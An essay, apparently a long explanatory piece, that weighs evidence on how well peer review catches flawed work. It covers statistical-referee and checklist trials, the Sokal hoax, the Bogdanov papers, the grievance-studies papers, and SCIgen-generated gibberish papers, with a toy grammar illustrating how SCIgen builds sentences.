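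The statistical referee is the most promising entry in the table, but both trials took place at one Spanish journal, *Medicina Clínica*, and together they analysed only 105 papers. One trial had final results for just 43 of its original 82 papers. In a later experiment at the same journal, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues took 92 papers that had already passed ordinary review and gave 51 of them an extra review by a senior statistician. He compared each paper with published guidelines on what a study of its kind should report. He spent an average of 28 minutes reading each paper and 41 minutes writing the review, and made 13 or 14 suggestions each time.

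Of the papers with an extra review, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the others. The main result was a gain of 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.54, so the extra review may have made no difference. One reason may be that authors don't always correct the faults referees find. They followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary referees. Cobo and colleagues think this is because authors find it hard to meet high methodological standards once the research is over. For instance, if nobody recorded why patients dropped out of a study, the authors can't supply that information when a referee asks for it.

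Mentoring looks less useful. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, half of the 78 trainee neurologists discussed their reviews of the error-filled papers with a senior colleague. By the end, their reviews were about as good as those of the trainees without mentors, scoring 3.25 against 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also did no better on a statistics test, on which both groups scored lower than they had at the start. The mentored trainees were more likely to say that the study had improved their understanding of research methods, but that isn't evidence that they had become better referees. Only 44 trainees reviewed the last paper, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

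### Giving one reviewer a short list

The largest improvement came from giving reviewers a narrower task. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. After some online training, each of them used a tool called COBPeer to check whether one manuscript reported specific information in eight areas, such as how patients were randomised and what harms were observed. The eight areas come from CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials. The reviewers also looked up the trial's public registration to see whether the authors had changed its primary outcome, the main result they had said they would measure.

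Pairs of experienced reviewers decided the right answers. The junior researchers classified an average of 6.39 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' ordinary referees. The two groups differed far more on the 421 items that were inadequate, of which the junior researchers flagged 352 (84%) and the ordinary referees 80 (19%). The ordinary referees flagged so few even though Chauvin and colleagues pooled the comments of two or three of them for each paper and counted an item as flagged if any one of them had raised it.

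The ordinary referees also flagged 20% of the adequate items, so an editor could not have used their comments to tell which items were inadequate. Someone who approved every item without reading the papers would have scored 5.46, which is higher than the referees' score. But this was not a fair test of the referees' ability, because nobody had asked them to check these nine items and they had the rest of the paper to assess. The junior researchers had no other task and knew they were in a study. The comparison shows how much ordinary review leaves unchecked, and that people with little experience can check some of it.

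This may also explain why the checklists in the systematic review made no difference. In one of those trials, the journal only suggested that referees use reporting guidelines, whereas COBPeer requires an answer to every question and gives the reviewer nothing else to do. Chauvin and colleagues also measured what reviewers noticed, rather than whether the paper improved.

The tool worked best where the answer was easy to verify. For trial registration, junior researchers found 89% of the omissions and wrongly flagged only 5% of the adequate papers. They did much worse on harms, flagging 97% of the inadequate papers but also 92% of the adequate ones. They noticed 22 of the 36 changed primary outcomes, while the ordinary referees noticed four. But they also reported a change in about 19 of the 83 papers without one. Across all nine items, about two in five of their complaints were false alarms,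 which an editor or a more experienced referee would have to sort out. And most of the items concern missing information, which an author who has invented the data can easily supply.

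## What did the Sokal hoax show?

No referee or outside physicist read Alan Sokal's hoax article before *Social Text* published it, although people often cite the hoax as a failure of peer review. The article was about quantum physics, and the editors who accepted it knew very little physics, unlike the referees in the migraine and *BMJ* experiments, who had trained to read the kind of medical research they were judging.

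### How Sokal wrote the article

Sokal, a physicist at New York University, thought that parts of the humanities had lost their intellectual rigour. According to NZ Skeptics, he got the idea for the hoax after reading *Higher Superstition*, a 1994 book that attacked some humanities scholars' writing about science, and checking its references. Sokal explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, the confession he published within weeks of the hoax, that he wanted to know whether a leading journal would print an article full of nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' beliefs.

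In the hoax article, *Transgressing the Boundaries* (1996), Sokal claimed that quantum gravity has progressive political implications. Quantum gravity is the unfinished theory that would combine Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things. In *Debunking the Conventional Wisdom about the Science Wars*, Stolzenberg quotes Sokal as saying that he built the article around the silliest quotations about mathematics and physics he could find from prominent French and American intellectuals. He invented none of the quotations, so some of the nonsense was already in print under respected names when the editors read it.

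Sokal surrounded the quotations with false physics and invalid arguments. For example, he cited a remark by Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum mechanics, that a complete account of an object may require several points of view that no single description can combine. From this, Sokal concluded that trained scientists have no right to a monopoly on producing scientific knowledge. Bohr's remark has no bearing on who should do science, because it is about how to describe things like light, which behaves as a wave in some experiments and as a particle in others.

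Sokal also flattered the people who would decide whether to publish. Katha Pollitt, in *Pomolotov Cocktail*, counted thirteen citations of Stanley Aronowitz, who had helped found the journal, and four of Andrew Ross, its co-editor. In one of them, Sokal wrote that Aronowitz had convincingly traced Bohr's and Heisenberg's view of reality to a political crisis in Central Europe around the First World War.

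### Two errors a physicist would have noticed

The first error concerns π, the circumference of a circle divided by its diameter in ordinary flat geometry. Sokal wrote that π and G, the number that gives the strength of gravity, were "formerly thought to be constant and universal" but that Einstein's theory had revealed their "ineluctable historicity". This would mean that π depends on its time and place, which is impossible. People have calculated π more accurately over the centuries, but the number itself has not changed. Einstein's theory does allow space to curve, and the ratio of circumference to diameter for a circle drawn in curved space can differ slightly from π, but this does not change the value of π. Unlike π, G has to be measured, but Einstein's theory also treats it as a constant.

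Sokal supported the claim about π with the fact that Einstein's equation keeps the same form however physicists label the points of space and time. But relabeling the points is like drawing a new grid on a map, which changes each mountain's coordinates and leaves its height the same. The equation even contains π as an ordinary fixed number. A physicist would have known the claim was absurd without doing any calculations.

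The second error is in a list of approaches to quantum gravity. Sokal began with real ones, including string theory, which treats the basic constituents of matter as tiny strings. He then presented the "morphogenetic field" as an exciting newer proposal. Biologists had used this term in studying how embryos develop, and the writer Rupert Sheldrake had turned it into what Sokal calls a bizarre New Age idea. Sokal invented the connection with gravity, which even Sheldrake had never claimed.

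A reader without training in physics would have had trouble picking out the invented theory. Sokal described the theory's field as a "symmetric second-rank tensor", which sounds like gibberish but is the correct name for the kind of mathematical object that represents gravity in Einstein's theory. The real theories in the list sound just as strange. A physicist who worked on quantum gravity would have known the real ones and questioned the one they had never heard of.

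Other errors took much less knowledge to spot. Sokal linked set theory's axiom of equality to political equality for women, and its axiom of choice to the "pro-choice" position on abortion. Set theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with collections of things, and its axiom of equality states that two sets with the same members are the same set. The axiom of choice states that, given a group of sets with no members in common, there is a set containing exactly one member of each, as the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explained in a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). The editors could have looked up what the axioms mean.

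Sokal thought it understandable that the editors could not judge the technical passages. He was more surprised that they did not object to the article's general lack of logic, or to its suggestion that the search for truth in science should give way to a political agenda. His criticism is fair, because the editors could have seen without knowing any physics that he was asserting things without arguing for them.

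### How *Social Text* came to print it

Ross wrote in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* in 1996 that the article arrived unsolicited and that the journal, after much hesitation, accepted it as the work of a progressive physicist. He later put it in a special issue on the "science wars", the dispute over what scholars in other fields were saying about science. Bruce Robbins, the other co-editor, recalls in *Belittled Magazine*, an essay from thirty years after the affair, that the article got only four readings, all positive, which was enough. Why Evolution Is True's *Sokal's hoax twenty years on* (2017) names Aronowitz and Ross among the four editors who approved it. *Social Text* had begun as a small left-wing magazine and, according to Robbins, had never used peer review.

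After Sokal's confession, Robbins and Ross defended themselves in *Lingua Franca*. New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair* quotes them as saying they had asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes, and that he was a "difficult, uncooperative author". They printed the article anyway. According to a passage quoted in *Lingua Franca* by Franco Moretti, a professor of literature, they had taken it for a scientist's earnest attempt to find support in postmodern philosophy for developments in his field. Ross also called it "a little hokey", according to Democracy's *The Science Wars Redux*.

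Sokal disputed this history in *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, saying that the editors' chronology conflicted with correspondence he had saved. According to Electronic Book Review's *sokal text*, he also said that he had asked for comments on the substance and received none. The editors gave their account only after he embarrassed them, so they had a motive to exaggerate their doubts. Even if their account is accurate, they asked for less philosophy and fewer footnotes but did not ask anyone whether the physics was right.

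Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, suggested in another letter to Lingua Franca that the editors either could not tell a parody from a real argument or were so eager to have a physicist on their side that they published something they thought was poor. Robbins came close to admitting the second explanation in *Reality and Social Text* (1996), where he said they had been too eager to welcome a "conveniently-credentialled ally". If that explanation is right, the editors missed the errors in the physics but noticed that the article was weak, and part of their failure was deciding to publish it anyway because of who had written it.

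Sokal's profession misled at least one other reader. Steven Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, admitted that he missed the hoax at first. He thought that Sokal, as a physicist, knew too little about the history of physics and so had fallen back on postmodern jargon. Astronomy (2017) reports that scientist friends who saw the article quickly took it for a parody or a sign of madness. The reactions of a few friends don't establish what a referee would have done, but they are easy to believe given errors as crude as the one about π.

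In *Scientific Expertise and Scholarly Language* (1996), a letter to *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a reader with no background in science said that he too would have missed the parody. He sympathised with the editors, but said he would not have edited a special issue on critiques of science. The editors seem to be at fault for not seeking expert help, since even an editor who can't recognise every error in an unfamiliar subject can ask someone who knows it better.

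### What the publication proves

The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected in *The New York Times* that scholars have to trust each other's sincerity and that Sokal had abused this trust. Boghossian and Nagel replied that a referee has to trust an author's report of an experiment, but that Sokal had not reported one. His whole argument was on the page, and a reader could judge it without knowing whether he believed it. They were right about sincerity, but the editors had also trusted Sokal, as a physicist, to get the physics right.

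An insincere argument can still be sound, so getting one published may prove little. The physicist Steven Weinberg, in *Sokal's Hoax*, imagines a labour union economist who sends a conservative magazine arguments against raising the minimum wage, believing them to be false. Sokal's hoax avoids this problem wherever he can point to a definite mistake, as he can with π. It is weaker where he relies on a quotation sounding silly, a complaint the mathematician Stolzenberg makes under the heading "'It Makes Me Laugh' Is Not an Argument".

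In his confession, Sokal called the hoax an "uncontrolled" experiment but still concluded that some fashionable parts of the American academic left were getting intellectually lazy. He claimed less in a later essay on what the affair does and does not prove, writing that not much follows from the mere fact that the article was published. In his view, its publication shows only that the editors of one rather marginal journal neglected their duty by publishing an article on quantum physics without consulting anyone who understood the subject. He didn't think it showed that cultural studies is nonsense or that standards in the field are generally low.

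The later version is much easier to defend. Sokal tested one journal with one article. He did not submit a sound article for comparison or test journals in other fields. Jay Lemke argued in *Re: Andrew Ross* (1996), a message to an academic mailing list, that a fair test would have used a journal with regular peer review. The papers in the later grievance-studies hoax, which was modelled on Sokal's, did go to journals of that kind.

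### The Bogdanov papers

If *Social Text* had asked a physicist to review Sokal's paper, the hoax would probably have failed. But physicists don't always reject empty papers in their own field. Igor and Grichka Bogdanov were French twins who presented science programmes on television. According to *Stuck in the Bog*, a blog post, Grichka received a doctorate in mathematics in 1999 and Igor one in physics in 2002. According to Peter Woit's *Bogdanovs Gain a New Supporter*, the brothers' papers on the beginning of the universe appeared in six refereed journals, and some were essentially identical.

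In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the brothers had written the papers as a hoax, as the mathematical physicist John Baez recounts in *The Bogdanoff Affair* (2010). Igor denied it in a message printed in The Register's *Bogdanov brothers deny bogosity* (2002), and the brothers continued to defend their work. Many physicists thought the papers worthless, whether or not they were a hoax. Distler, a physicist who had read them, described them as buzzwords from several fields strung together into grammatical but meaningless prose.

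One of the journals, *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, had accepted its paper in August 2001. It usually consulted two independent experts. After the rumour spread, the journal's editorial board said that the paper did not meet its standards and expressed regret that it had got through.

In *The Bogdanov Affair* (2004), Baez published referees' reports on three of the papers. Two of the reports consist mainly of a summary and corrections to spelling and style, so these referees had at least read the text closely enough to find typing errors. The referee for *Classical and Quantum Gravity* also asked for many clarifications. That referee had presumably found parts of the paper hard to follow, but seems to have assumed that the authors could explain them. Eli Hawkins, who refereed another of the brothers' papers for *Journal of Physics A*, recommended rejection.

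Woit went too far in taking the affair as strong evidence that refereeing in theoretical physics had broken down, because nobody knows how many other referees rejected the papers, as Hawkins did. The comparison with Sokal is also imperfect, since he told everyone what was wrong with his article, whereas the Bogdanovs insisted that their papers were sound. The case against them therefore rests on the judgement of other physicists. A student could have spotted Sokal's mistakes, but a referee may need days to work out whether a dense paper on the early universe is meaningless or just badly written. The Bogdanov papers also drew on several specialised areas, so a referee who knew one may have taken the rest on trust, much as the editors of *Social Text* had done with physics.

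Sokal's hoax is evidence that a few editors trusted an author on a subject they did not understand. It doesn't show how often experts miss errors in their own field, because none of the people who approved the article was an expert in physics. The Bogdanov affair shows that expert referees can pass a paper many of their colleagues consider empty, but not how often they do.

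## What did the grievance-studies papers show?

In 2017 and 2018 three other critics of the academic left tried a hoax like Sokal's on a larger scale. They were Helen Pluckrose, a writer who had studied literature, James Lindsay, a mathematician, and Peter Boghossian, a philosopher at Portland State University (not the Paul Boghossian who had answered Stanley Fish). They wrote 20 papers and sent them to peer-reviewed journals, which had accepted seven by the time journalists uncovered the hoax.

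They used "grievance studies" for research on gender, race, sexuality and body weight that they thought was based more on social grievances than on truth. In October 2018 they described the project in *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship*, a long essay in Areo, an online magazine that Pluckrose edited. They also put the papers online with many of the referees' reports, so others could check much of their account.

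### From obvious hoaxes to plausible papers

The project followed an unconvincing first attempt. In May 2017 Lindsay and Boghossian published a hoax paper claiming, among other things, that penises are conceptually a cause of climate change. The journal charged its authors a fee and had low standards. A gender-studies journal had already rejected the paper, according to Mikko Lagerspetz (2020), a sociologist at Åbo Akademi University in Finland. Lindsay and Boghossian accepted that much of the criticism of the hoax was fair. For the new project they decided to submit to well-ranked journals, pay no fees, and admit that a paper was a hoax if an editor or referee asked.

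The authors started each paper from a conclusion they thought absurd or unethical, then looked for published work they could cite to support it. All their citations were real. They submitted the papers under invented names or, with his permission, the name of Richard Baldwin, a retired history professor. They made the changes referees asked for, and if a journal rejected a paper, they could send it to another journal. *Sex Roles* published a paper about a restaurant chain after *Men and Masculinities* had rejected it.

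The earliest papers were crude, and editors rejected them without sending them to referees. By November 2017 the authors had concluded that they were wrong to expect leading gender-studies journals to publish an obvious hoax. They read more of the literature and learned to imitate its style. Within a few months, the share of their papers that editors sent to referees rose from zero to 94.4%. The early failure is evidence that editors in these fields could recognise blatant nonsense, but people who cite the project usually leave it out and mention the acceptances.

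### Seven acceptances

When the authors stopped, seven papers were still undecided. Two were awaiting a decision after revision, one was with its first referees, and the authors had run out of time to resubmit the other four. They had given up on six more. They had received more than 40 reports from editors and referees, and four invitations to review other people's papers, which they declined. They guessed that at least 10 papers, and probably 12, would eventually have been accepted. The success rate is lower per submission than per paper, because they sent some papers to several journals.

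| Subject of the accepted paper | Journal | Based on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| How owners react when dogs mount each other | *Gender, Place and Culture* | Invented observations | Published |
| Men's conversation in a restaurant with scantily dressed waitresses | *Sex Roles* | Invented field notes | Published |
| Why straight men seldom use sex toys on themselves | *Sexuality and Culture* | Invented data | Published |
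| "Fat bodybuilding" as a non-competitive display | *Fat Studies* | Theory | Published |
| Why hoaxes aimed at social-justice research are unethical | *Hypatia* | Theory | Accepted |
| Feminist solidarity, modelled on a chapter of *Mein Kampf* | *Affilia* | Theory | Accepted |
| Feminist spirituality | *Journal of Poetry Therapy* | Verse and personal reflection | Accepted |

The last of these is not evidence of how referees perform, because Lagerspetz found that the journal had accepted it without peer review. Lindsay wrote it in under six hours, with help from a program that generates teenage poetry.

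Five of the 20 papers contained invented data, according to Cole (2021), in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*. (Geoff Cole is a cognitive scientist at the University of Essex, and not the Cole who tested how well readers find discrepancies in a trial report.) Journals accepted three of those five, compared with four of the other 15. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi took this difference as a sign that the journals preferred claims backed by evidence. With so few papers, the difference could be luck, but such a preference would be sensible.

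Referees questioned some of the invented data. In one paper, four men supposedly watched 2,328 hours of pornography in a year and took a psychological test before and after each session. A referee for *Porn Studies* told the authors to remove the numbers, because a statistical analysis of four people made no sense. The referee still wanted the paper published in some form. A referee of the restaurant paper also raised concerns about the rigour of its data, but *Sex Roles* published it.

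### The dog-park paper

The paper that ended the project was credited to Helen Wilson, an invented researcher with a doctorate in feminist studies, at an invented institute called the Portland Ungendering Research Initiative. In the copy of *Dog Park* on Lindsay's website, New Discourses, Wilson says she spent nearly 1,000 hours over a year watching dogs and their owners in three parks in Portland, Oregon. She reports 847 dog fights and 1,004 occasions on which one dog mounted another that seemed unwilling, which she calls rape. She also says she examined the genitals of slightly fewer than 10,000 dogs. She reports that owners tried to intervene in 97% of the incidents between two males, but in only 32% of those in which a male mounted a female. She concludes that dog parks are "rape-condoning spaces" from which we can learn about sexual violence among humans.

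The authors sent the paper to *Gender, Place and Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography. In November 2017 its managing editor declined to send it to referees because it did not engage with debates in that field, but said she hoped to see a different version. The authors met this objection by reading and citing more. In January 2018, after referees had read the new version, the editor asked for moderate revisions. One referee called it "a wonderful paper" and praised the fieldwork.

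According to the editor's letter, the referees did question the method and the definition of rape, and they noted that the author had not considered how a dog's fur colour is linked to its breed. The third referee suggested that the study might really be about how people project human ideas of rape onto animals. This is a serious objection because all of Wilson's main figures depend on her judgement of whether a dog was willing.

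The authors replied by inventing more detail. Lagerspetz points out that they described the data collection more precisely in the next version. The published paper also discusses at length how hard it is for a human to tell what a dog wants, and explains that Wilson had no training in identifying breeds. More detail about a method helps referees judge an honest study, but here it only gave them more fiction. The journal accepted the paper less than four weeks after asking for revisions, and later chose it as one of 12 lead articles to mark its 25th anniversary.

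No referee could have told from the text that Wilson had never visited the parks, but the published version contains contradictions that a reader could find without any data. Wilson reports that owners hit dogs 39 times and that 29 of these dogs were female, which leaves ten males. Yet she later says that 14 of the 39 blows were a response to one male dog mounting another. She also counts 29 electric shocks from collars in one sentence and 15 in the next. In their essay, the hoaxers call the paper's statistics implausible but do not mention these contradictions, so they may have made them by accident. The referees read an earlier draft, which may not have contained them. If it did, the referees missed the same kind of discrepancy as most readers of the contradictory trial report.

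The paper appeared online in May 2018, and Real Peer Review, a Twitter account that makes fun of bad scholarship, drew attention to it. Robby Soave wrote in Reason's *This Study, 'Rape Culture and Queer Performativity at Urban Dog Parks,' Is, Uh, Real* that he first suspected a hoax but decided it wasn't one. A reporter for Campus Reform, a news site about universities, then looked into the author. According to al-Gharbi, the reporter could not find anyone else at Wilson's institute, or any university that remembered Wilson as a student. Campus Reform's *Academic journal duped by author of ‘dog rape culture’ article* reports that she also found the institute's website had gone up four days after Wilson submitted her research. When *The Wall Street Journal* also began asking questions, the authors confessed to the newspaper, which published the story on 2 October.

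The editors of Gender, Place & Culture retracted the paper because its author's identity was invented. Journalists and mocking outsiders had exposed the paper by checking who Wilson was, so Lagerspetz gives the scientific community too much credit by counting this as a case of the community detecting a fraud. Nobody seems to have shown that the data were false before the authors admitted it.

### What the authors concluded

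In their essay, Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian wrote that they had found excellent reasons to doubt the rigour of some work on gender and race. They added that their results did not show that academia was corrupt, or that all scholars in these fields were corrupt. But they also made the much stronger claim that "just about anything can be made to work" if it suits the field's moral views and its author knows the literature. As al-Gharbi points out, journals rejected most of their submissions, which contradicts this claim.

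The hoaxers considered the referees' comments more revealing than the acceptances. The comments they published included friendly suggestions about a paper claiming that a man who fantasises about a woman without her consent commits a kind of sexual violence. The journal had rejected that paper. One of its referees, David Schieber, complained in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that the hoaxers had quoted him selectively and used his attempt to help a rejected author as evidence against his whole field. Many referees try to be encouraging even when they recommend rejection, so their verdicts are better evidence of what they thought than the tone of their comments.

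The political scientist Yascha Mounk, who nicknamed the affair "Sokal squared", defended the project on narrower grounds. He argued that the authors had set out to show that leading journals in these fields could publish worthless papers, and had succeeded. In his view, they had never promised to measure how often journals publish bad work.

Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian later changed how they described their papers. Cole (2020), in *Why the “Hoax” Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated*, argued that *Fat Studies* should restore the bodybuilding paper because an author's private opinion of an argument has no bearing on its merit. In their 2021 reply, *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, the three agreed that the journal should restore it and that people should not think of the papers as hoaxes. According to Cole, they now reserved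 the word "hoax" for papers that were almost entirely nonsense, like Sokal's, and said they had imitated what these journals normally publish.

As Cole reconstructs the hoaxers' reasoning, their papers were like others in the field and were ludicrous, so the field supports ludicrous ideas. The acceptances are some evidence that the papers were like others in the field, since referees treated them as normal work, but not that they were ludicrous, which depends on the hoaxers' own opinion of what they wrote. In the papers with invented data, the worst fault is the invention itself, which other work in the field need not share.

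### Missing controls and invented data

Cole considers the lack of a control group the project's most basic weakness. The authors did not send comparable papers to journals in other fields, so we can't tell whether gender studies journals are easier to fool than economics journals, for example. In their reply, they said that producing rigorous scholarship for such a comparison would have taken several months. That was a real obstacle, but the evidence is still missing. The objection doesn't undermine Mounk's narrow claim, because one example is enough to show that something can happen. But the authors also wanted universities to review these fields in particular, and justifying that requires the comparison.

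Sociology provides a rough comparison. Gabriel Rossman, a sociologist whom al-Gharbi quotes, found that sociology journals rejected the papers all six times, while journals in gender and cultural studies accepted them or invited a revision in 11 of 15 cases. Sociologists may have higher standards, or, as al-Gharbi suggests, the hoaxers may have imitated sociology badly because they knew less about the field, where researchers prefer statistical evidence.

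The invented data make the acceptances still harder to interpret. Unlike Sokal's editors, the referees of the dog-park paper had to take the author's word for what she had seen. The hoaxers compared themselves to investigators who try to get fake passports through border control. Cole answered that border officers look for fake passports, whereas referees assume that authors are honest.

The hoaxers also said their data were so preposterous that referees should have noticed. Cole disagrees. He argues that few scientists would find it hard to believe that someone saw ten dogs an hour and recorded their sex, and he cites a real study in which researchers watched dogs mate over 12 months. His version makes the claim sound more ordinary than it was, because Wilson said she had closely examined the dogs' genitals and asked some owners about their sexual orientation. A referee might reasonably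 have asked how she got through a dog about every six minutes while also counting fights and insults.

There was also an ethical objection. In December 2018 Portland State's ethics board told Boghossian that he should have obtained its approval. He and his co-authors protested in Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019) that nobody can audit people after warning them. Godlee and her colleagues had also tested some referees without telling them, but with a journal's cooperation. Al-Gharbi notes that researchers who submit fake papers have usually stopped them before publication, so that nobody cites them as real.

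### Learning from the referees

In the correspondence that the authors had posted online, Lagerspetz found 37 referee reports on 11 manuscripts, averaging 1,037 words each. The reports contained 97 suggestions for further reading. One paper received six reports before the journal accepted it, and one of its referees remarked that authors seldom followed reviewers' comments so conscientiously.

The authors' papers therefore improved, at least by the journals' standards. Lagerspetz concludes that the project ended up testing whether three educated people from neighbouring subjects could learn to write an acceptable paper with expert help. As they learned, the difference between a hoax and an ordinary paper became less clear. The authors might answer that this was their point, since they believed the standards they were learning were bad. Even so, the acceptances are weak evidence of whether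 referees can spot an incompetent outsider, because the referees had helped to make the authors less incompetent.

Peer review has this weakness whenever an author is dishonest. A referee who explains what is wrong with a paper also tells the author what to change before trying again, and some changes, such as a better description of imaginary fieldwork, remove the signs of a problem without fixing it.

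Lagerspetz also compared the journals' impact factors, which measure how often researchers cite their recent articles. The average was 0.891 for the journals that accepted a paper and 1.583 for those that rejected one. The more influential journals may have had better referees, but they also tend to reject more papers of every sort, so the difference doesn't show that their referees or editors recognised these papers as bad.

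### Did the papers say what their authors said?

Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, compares the hoax papers with what the hoaxers said about them afterwards. His most serious charge is that the hoaxers exaggerated how outrageous the papers were, and that journalists believed them without reading the papers. He credits Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), then doctoral students at the London School of Economics, with making a similar complaint within weeks of the story breaking.

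The dog-park paper is a good test of his case. The hoaxers wrote in their essay that the paper grew out of the idea that "we should train men like we do dogs". Pluckrose said on British television in 2021 that the paper recommended training men with "something like electric collars". Cole replies that every mention of dog training in the paper is metaphorical.

The text mostly supports Cole. Wilson writes that men might be "metaphorically ‘shocked’" out of treating sexual violence as normal, and she proposes training such as harassment courses at workplaces and universities. She even condemns hitting dogs. Pluckrose's description was wrong, and a referee who approved the paper was not endorsing electric collars for men.

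But Cole makes the paper sound more sensible than it is. Wilson also recommends "openly and suddenly yelling" at men when they begin making sexual advances, and notes that yelling worked on dogs. She means this literally. Her first reason for not putting men on leashes is that it is not "politically feasible". Cole also quotes a sentence from the paper that calls the dog training "purely metaphorical", but that sentence is not in the authors' copy.

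His case is stronger for the papers based on *Mein Kampf*. On a popular podcast, Lindsay and Boghossian agreed with the host that they had taken Hitler's actual words and replaced Jews with white men. Cole ran the accepted paper through two plagiarism checkers, one of which found a similarity of 0.2% and the other none. He found some parallels, such as a warning against half-measures, but they were general enough to fit many political programmes. Al-Gharbi cites a historian of Nazism who reached a similar conclusion and added that the hoaxers had chosen one of the least racist parts of the book. The referees at *Affilia* had no realistic chance of recognising the source, and little reason to object to what was left of it.

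Cole thinks the hoaxers wrote their account in a hurry and misremembered their own papers, although he admits that this is speculation. He doesn't accuse them of lying.

He also tested whether other people shared the hoaxers' idea of the absurd. He and a colleague showed 400 adults the hoaxers' short summary of the bodybuilding paper. Only 9.8% called the idea ludicrous, and most agreed with it. The summary left out some of the paper's odder claims, such as that fat bodybuilding is already a sport, and members of the public are not the best judges of whether an argument is rigorous. But the result also shows why it is hard to use these papers to measure how well referees catch flaws, since the hoaxers and their critics disagree about whether the bodybuilding paper's main idea was a flaw.

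## How did computer-generated and fatally flawed papers get accepted?

People can argue about whether the bodybuilding paper had a point, but the SCIgen papers and John Bohannon's cancer paper clearly deserved rejection. SCIgen, a program written by MIT students, strings words together at random, yet publishers have put more than 200 of its papers into the scientific record. Bohannon's paper made sense, but it contained errors that invalidated its conclusion.

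### How SCIgen writes a paper

Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo spent a week or two on SCIgen, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. Krohn had earlier helped to found an online study guide with a generator of high-school essays, and SCIgen works in the same way. It uses a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or with more symbols. This toy grammar has four rules, with a bar between the options:

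```
SENTENCE → OPENING that THING can be made PROPERTY and PROPERTY
OPENING  → We confirm | Many physicists would agree
THING    → compilers | spreadsheets | the evaluation of THING
PROPERTY → stochastic | empathic | compact
```

The program starts with SENTENCE and keeps replacing the words in capitals with randomly chosen options until only ordinary words remain. For example, it might replace OPENING with "Many physicists would agree" and THING with "the evaluation of THING", then replace the new THING with "spreadsheets". If it then picks "empathic" and "compact" for the two properties, the result is "Many physicists would agree that the evaluation of spreadsheets can be made empathic and compact."

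These rules would yield only 36 sentences without the option that repeats THING. With that option, they can yield an unlimited number, because an evaluation can always be the evaluation of another evaluation. "Context-free" means that the program replaces each symbol regardless of the words around it. The sentences are therefore grammatical but rarely mean anything. For example, no rule prevents the program from describing an evaluation as "empathic".

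The students wrote SCIgen's much longer grammar by hand, and the program also produces graphs, figures and citations, according to their *SCIgen* page at MIT. The abstract of their best-known paper, "Rooter", includes the claim that "SMPs can be made stochastic, cacheable, and interposable" (SMPs are computers whose processors share a memory). *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes SCIgen's papers as practically indistinguishable from human ones until someone who could expect to understand a real paper on the subject tries to understand them. A reader from another field might assume they couldn't follow the paper because they didn't know the subject well enough.

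### Pranks on conferences and journals

In 2005 the students sent two computer-generated papers to the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics, which was notorious among computer scientists for its emails asking for submissions. The organisers accepted "Rooter" and rejected the other. None of the three referees had sent a report by the deadline, and Nagib Callaos, one of the organisers, thought it might be unfair to refuse a paper that no referee had refused (Frost, *Scientific Conference Falls for Gibberish Prank*, 2005).

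The conference's stated policy was to accept papers when reviewers didn't respond, and these "non-reviewed" papers had recently made up 10% to 15% of its programme. Callaos also said that a referee had warned the organisers about a submission that looked like a joke, but he didn't say which one. After the story spread, the organisers withdrew the students' invitation, but the students rented a room in the same hotel and gave randomly generated talks there.

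A journal may claim to have used referees when it did not. In 2009 Philip Davis, a doctoral student at Cornell, and Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, sent a SCIgen paper to *The Open Information Science Journal*. They listed their employer as the Center for Research in Applied Phrenology, or CRAP. Grant's *OA publisher accepts fake paper* reports that the journal told them it had accepted the paper after peer review and asked for $800, but it sent no referees' comments. Earlier that year, another journal from the same publisher had rejected a SCIgen paper after what looked like a real review.

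One SCIgen paper did receive a written review. In 2008 a hoaxer using the name Herbert Schlangemann got it into a conference in Wuhan co-sponsored by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes a large share of computing research. The reviewer repeated the paper's nonsense about an "amphibious algorithm" as if it were a finding, then advised the author to develop his ideas more cogently. The reviewer had evidently copied phrases from the paper without trying to understand them.

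### Generated papers in the published record

The pranksters admitted what they had done, but Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, searched for papers that nobody had admitted to generating. SCIgen draws on a fixed stock of phrases, so he wrote software to look for its characteristic vocabulary. He found more than 120 generated papers in the published proceedings of over 30 conferences held between 2008 and 2013. Springer had published 16 of them and the IEEE more than 100, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. Both publishers removed the papers.

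It isn't clear who, if anyone, had read these papers. Springer confirmed that its conferences had used peer review. The IEEE would not say whether its conferences were supposed to use it, although IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of its American arm, wrote that the papers had reportedly been reviewed. Labbé did not know why people had submitted the papers, or whether all the named authors knew about the submissions. One named author said he first heard of his paper when conference organisers contacted his university.

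Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, later searched much more of the literature. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021) reports 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and removed another 34 without explanation. They were still distributing the other 197, and selling some of them, with no warning to readers. Cabanac's *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) puts the total at 262, including papers from similar programs, such as one that generates mathematics. It also reports that several publishers retracted papers within months of hearing about them.

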